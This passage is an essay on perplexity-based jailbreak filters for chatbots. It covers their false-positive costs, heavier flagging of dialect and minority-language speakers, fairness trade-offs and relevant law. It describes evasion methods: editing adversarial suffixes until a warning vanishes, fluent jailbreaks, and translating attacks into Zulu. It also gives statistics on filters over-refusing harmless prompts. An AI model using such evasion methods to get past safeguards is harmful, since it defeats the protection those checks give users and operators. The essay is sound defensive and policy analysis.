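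Explanations can also help attackers, who could edit an adversarial suffix until the warning disappears. If a filter uses GPT-2 and a published threshold, anyone can already calculate the score, so highlighting a passage tells attackers almost nothing new. Explanations reveal more when the classifier is private, especially if the notice includes an exact score. A service could identify the type of check and the flagged passage without giving the score, and limit repeated attempts.

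An appeal in a chat service also has to be fast. A person who asks how to treat a burn can't wait two days for a reviewer. The most practical appeal is a button that immediately sends the same prompt to a stronger check. The only added security risk comes from attacks that the stronger check misses. Running that check automatically is fairer because it doesn't depend on who has the confidence to complain. Human review is still useful for account penalties, where a reviewer can look at a pattern of flags and a few hours' delay does less harm.

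A successful appeal should release the answer and also remove the flag from the account's record. Otherwise a person whose dialect triggers the filter could win every appeal and still build up a high risk score. Successful appeals could also supply harmless examples for the next calibration sample. Attackers might appeal over strange but harmless prompts until the filter treated their style as normal, so an operator would need to limit how many examples any one account could add.

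## When does the security gain justify unequal service?

Unequal service is easiest to justify when the filter stops serious attacks that nothing else would stop, and when a wrongly flagged user loses very little. A perplexity filter strict enough to catch every suffix attack usually doesn't meet these conditions, mainly because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks.

### One million prompts

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, and 1,000 of them are attacks. The table uses the rates reported earlier for NVIDIA's beginning-and-end test and for Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt filter, with the whole-prompt filter's detection rate rounded up to 100%.

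| | 98% detection, 0.04% false positives | 100% detection, 6.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 980 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 400 | 62,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 71% | 1.6% |

The second filter catches 20 more attacks and flags about 62,500 more harmless prompts, or roughly 3,100 for each extra attack. An operator should prefer it only if stopping one more attack is worth wrongly flagging that many prompts. That might be true if the attacks seek help with a biological weapon, but it seems unlikely if they seek a rude limerick.

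Both columns are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that every attack contains a gibberish suffix. If only 100 of the 1,000 attacks did and the rest were fluent enough to pass, the first filter would catch 98 attacks, and about 20% of its flags would be correct.

Real users' prompts also trigger more false positives than curated test prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a windowed perplexity filter to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions, then ran it on two collections of prompts from real chatbot users. It flagged 12–17% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model and the collection. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but average detection across 12 types of attack fell from 23–36% to 12–25%.

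At a stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts, average detection was between 9% and 17%. If the 1,000 attacks were spread evenly over the 12 types, such a filter would catch at most about 170 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless prompts.

Other kinds of detector have the same problem when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines software meant to detect AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector scored a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time, but when one case in 1,000 was an attack, its precision was 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for each true one. Even when 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for each true one. It also flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of difficult ones, so its precision would depend heavily on an operator's mix of harmless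 cases.

### Who gets the false flags

Suppose that 10% of the harmless prompts have a false positive rate of 3.9%, the earlier estimate for African American English (AAE), and that the rest have a rate of 1%. If s is the smaller group's share of harmless prompts and r is its false positive rate divided by everyone else's, its share of the false flags is

sr / (sr + 1 − s)

With s at 0.1 and r at 3.9, this comes to 30%. In the example of one million prompts, the smaller group would get about 3,900 of the 12,900 false flags, and the overall false positive rate would be 1.3%.

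At the earlier lenient threshold, the estimated false-flag rates are 0.04% for standard English and 0.26% for AAE. The same tenth of prompts would then receive 42% of the false flags, but that would be only about 260 flags.

### Three ways to be fair

A company could call its filter fair if it applies the same threshold to everyone, if harmless users in every group are equally likely to be flagged (equal false positive rates), or if flags are equally likely to be correct in every group (equal precision). All three standards sound reasonable, but a filter usually can't meet them all at once.

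Suppose one in 1,000 prompts is an attack in the larger of two groups, and two in 1,000 are in the smaller. Their scores follow the earlier calibration example, where harmless text averages 0.56 nats higher in the smaller group and the hypothetical attacks are the same in both. The company keeps the larger group's threshold fixed and adjusts the smaller group's to meet each standard.

| | False positive rate | Detection rate | Precision |
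|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 1.0% | 88% | 8.1% |
| Smaller group, same threshold | 3.9% | 88% | 4.4% |
| Smaller group, equal false positive rate | 1.0% | 73% | 12.8% |
| Smaller group, equal precision | 1.8% | 80% | 8.1% |

Meeting any one of these standards means violating the other two. Closing the dialect gap would not remove the conflict. If harmless text scored the same in both groups, a single threshold would give both a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 88%, but precision would be 8.1% in the larger group and 15% in the smaller one, because attacks are more common there.

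Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this. If p is the share of a group's prompts that are attacks,

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

If a filter has the same precision and detection rate for two groups, the group with twice the attack rate must have about twice the false positive rate.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides' numbers could be correct, even though they disagreed about fairness, because 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended.

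Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three fairness conditions. A given score should mean the same probability in every group, people who have the predicted trait should get the same average score in every group, and people who lack the trait should also get the same average score in every group. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in each group. The proof covers human judgement as well as software, so reviewers would face the same conflict.

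For a filter that refuses prompts, equal false positive rates seem the best of the three standards. Precision helps a reviewer decide how seriously to take a flag, but it doesn't help a harmless user. Equal precision would require some harmless people to receive more false flags because strangers who write like them attack more often. The drawback of equal false positive rates is that more of the smaller group's attacks get through.

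### Nobody knows the attack rates

A company that wanted equal precision would first have to know what share of prompts in each language or dialect are attacks. Estimating a rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes a sample of about 100,000 randomly chosen prompts, which would contain about 100 attacks. Fluent readers would have to judge that many prompts for each language or dialect.

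Counting flags takes much less work, but it builds the filter's bias into the estimated attack rates. If the two groups in the example had the same attack rate, one in 1,000, the shared threshold would flag 1.1% of the larger group's prompts and 4.0% of the smaller group's. A company that treated flags as attacks would conclude that the smaller group attacks more than three times as often, and it might tighten the filter for that group. Crime data can be biased in the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as a future arrest, and arrests depend partly on where the police look.

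Attackers also choose their language. Translation into Zulu is one of the 12 types of attack that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. English speakers with translation software could therefore raise the attack rate for Zulu even if no Zulu speaker did anything wrong, and under equal precision the filter would then flag more harmless Zulu speakers.

### Arguments for filtering

Perplexity filters take little compute, since a small model needs only one pass over the prompt, and they stop some automated attacks that more sophisticated detectors miss. At the 1% setting, the windowed filter that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught every example of one suffix attack on three of four models, but only a quarter of them on the fourth. The trajectory detector described earlier, which follows a prompt through the model's layers, caught no more than 0.4% of the same attacks on any model. The examples all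 made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix, so they tested the filter on only a narrow range of attacks. Still, Tehabsim and colleagues reasonably regard perplexity as a useful addition to other detectors.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) makes a broader case for filters in general. Current filters often block existing jailbreaks, especially those not designed to evade a filter. Plenty of attackers presumably copy a published prompt and give up if it fails, so even an imperfect filter can stop them. The paper also warns that too many false positives will frustrate users, since most requests are harmless.

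A third argument is that filters protect the communities they burden. Speakers of minority languages are often targets of abuse, and they suffer when a filter works badly in their language. Sabadin and colleagues found that one guard model missed 77% of implicit hate in romanised Hindi. Loosening the filters could leave these speakers with even less protection.

This is a good argument for harm classifiers that work in Hindi, but a poor one for perplexity filters, which can't detect hate at all. It is also weaker for chatbots than for social networks. Abuse posted in Hindi mostly reaches people who read Hindi, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in Hindi to get a phishing email can send it to anyone.

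### Arguments against, and a reply

The main objection is that honest users often can't change their wording to avoid being flagged, while attackers can. Fluent jailbreaks already get past perplexity filters. A person with dyslexia can't decide to stop misspelling words. Speakers of African American English may be able to switch to standard English, but having to do so is itself unequal service.

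The imbalance gets worse over time as attackers learn to write prompts that pass. Suppose nine in ten do. In the example of one million prompts, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% would then catch 88 attacks instead of 880, and its precision would fall from 8.1% to 0.9%. It would still flag the same 10,000 harmless prompts, so people whose writing is unusual would bear the same burden for much less security.

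Defenders of filtering can answer that rewording an attack to evade a filter can also weaken it. Boreiko and colleagues found that stronger attacks lost some of their effectiveness when they had to get past a perplexity filter. That is a fair point in favor of a lenient filter, but it doesn't justify 3,100 false flags to catch one more attack.

Some of the attacks a filter stops would have done no harm anyway. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had classed as successful jailbreaks, and only three gave the attacker something harmful they could act on. The sample is small, but if the same proportion held for the 20 extra attacks in the first example, only one or two would have given the attacker anything harmful to act on.

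The best reply to the objection is that the burden can be made small. A lenient threshold reduces the number of false flags, a mild consequence makes each one less harmful, and better engineering can do both. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic. On one million prompts, that would be 3,800 refusals, compared with 500 for the newest version, which was the hardest to break of those they tested. These classifiers detect harm rather than anomalies, but no company can justify a high false positive rate on security grounds if a better design would be more secure and refuse fewer prompts.

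### From a short delay to a closed account

How much unequal flagging matters depends mostly on what a flag does. If two people each send ten messages a day to a service with false positive rates of 1% for standard English and 3.9% for African American English (AAE), the standard English writer gets about 37 false flags a year and the AAE writer gets about 142.

| Consequence of a flag | Cost per year, standard English | Cost per year, AAE |
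|---|---|---|
| Two-second delay | 1.2 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Refusal that takes two minutes to get around | 1.2 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Weaker model for the rest of the conversation | 33 conversations | 100 conversations |

The ratio in the first two rows is the same, but few people would object to waiting an extra three and a half minutes a year if it stopped real attacks, while they could reasonably complain about losing several hours to rewording harmless questions. The third row applies the earlier estimate for 20-message conversations. Getting a worse model in more than half of them is hard to describe as the same service.

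Account penalties are the most dangerous because they add flags together, so the lenient threshold, which did little harm when a flag meant a delay, becomes a serious problem. Suppose a service uses that threshold, which flags 0.04% of messages in standard English and 0.26% in AAE, and closes an account after three flags in one month. If each message is an independent risk, someone who sends 300 messages that month has a 0.026% chance of losing the account if they write in standard English and a 4.4% chance if they write in AAE. AAE messages are 6.5 times as likely to be flagged, but the AAE writer is about 170 times as likely to lose the account.

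Closed accounts are common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026, and an earlier edition covers the previous six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. These figures can't show how many people lost an account because of how they write, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service or signing up from an unsupported country, and successful appeals are a poor measure of mistakes. But the 42,000 overturned bans show that many accounts are wrongly closed. People banned from Anthropic's consumer plans for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data, so they don't have to lose their past work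 as well.

Nothing in the published evidence would justify closing an account on perplexity alone.

### What the law requires

European law comes closest to addressing the problem. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Race Equality Directive, covers private companies that offer services to the public. It requires EU countries to prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. A perplexity threshold could fit that description. The company would have a defence if the threshold served a legitimate aim and was an "appropriate and necessary" way to achieve it.

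Stopping jailbreaks is surely a legitimate aim. Whether a filter is appropriate should depend on how many attacks it catches, and whether it is necessary should depend on the alternatives. A company that refused every flagged prompt would have to explain why it didn't run a second check first.

The directive also requires the company to prove that it did not discriminate once a claimant establishes facts that suggest it did. National law may accept statistics as evidence, so a claimant could send the same harmless questions in two language varieties and count the refusals. But the directive covers racial and ethnic origin, not language or disability as such. Someone who mixes German and Turkish would have to show that the filter's treatment of mixed text disadvantages people of Turkish origin. No court seems to have applied the directive to a chat filter.

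California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers more characteristics. As published in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), it entitles everyone in the state to full and equal services from businesses, whatever their race, national origin, disability or primary language. The California Legislature (2015) added primary language to the list. The Act's definition of race also includes traits associated with race, such as hair texture and hairstyles like braids and locs, and a lawyer could try to argue that AAE is another such trait.

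Two clauses would make such a case difficult. The first excludes claims to rights or privileges that are limited in the same way for people of every race, disability and primary language, so a company could argue that a single threshold treats everyone alike. Under the second, the Act does not require a business to offer services in languages other than English. A company whose gateway rejects all Polish prompts could rely on that clause. It is less clear that a company could if it advertised its chatbot in Polish and then wrongly refused Polish speakers more often than other users. Disabled users have another route, because any violation of the federal Americans with Disabilities Act also violates the Unruh Act.

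Federal protection against unequal effects has shrunk. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which could include a university or hospital with a chatbot. Federal agencies used to apply it to policies with discriminatory effects as well as to intentional discrimination. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed liability for effects alone from its regulations, citing a presidential order "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible (Federal Register, 2025). The Education Department has made the same change, and so did the health department in July 2026, according to LeadingAge, an association of services for older people. A filter that unintentionally flags one group more often is now unlikely to breach these regulations.

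New state laws on automated decisions may not fill the gap. Colorado had passed a law requiring companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but a replacement signed in May dropped that duty and covers only systems used for "consequential decisions" (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Refusing to answer a question probably doesn't count as a consequential decision. Colorado's new law and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

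The nearest American precedent comes from consumer law. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairly harming customers with facial recognition meant to spot shoplifters. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* describes it as the agency's first case of this kind based on alleged algorithmic bias. The system produced thousands of false matches. In one incident, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of what they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

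In its complaint, the FTC (2023) objected to the lack of testing as well as the errors. Rite Aid had not measured the system's accuracy before using it, had not checked whether mistakes fell more on some groups, and had no reliable record of false matches. The agency didn't have error rates by race either, and relied on confidence scores. Alerts in mainly Black and Asian areas more often had low scores, which made them more likely to be wrong. The FTC concluded that the benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh the harm.

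A chatbot company that never measured its false positives by dialect or language would be open to much the same criticism. But the FTC filed a proposed settlement along with its complaint against Rite Aid, so no court had to decide whether biased errors alone were unlawful. The case led to a five-year ban on the company's use of facial recognition (Axios, *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban*, 2023). Rite Aid's customers also faced much more than a two-second delay: they were searched, publicly accused and removed from shops where they needed to buy medicine. Wrongly closing an account that someone depends on for work would be a more plausible test case.
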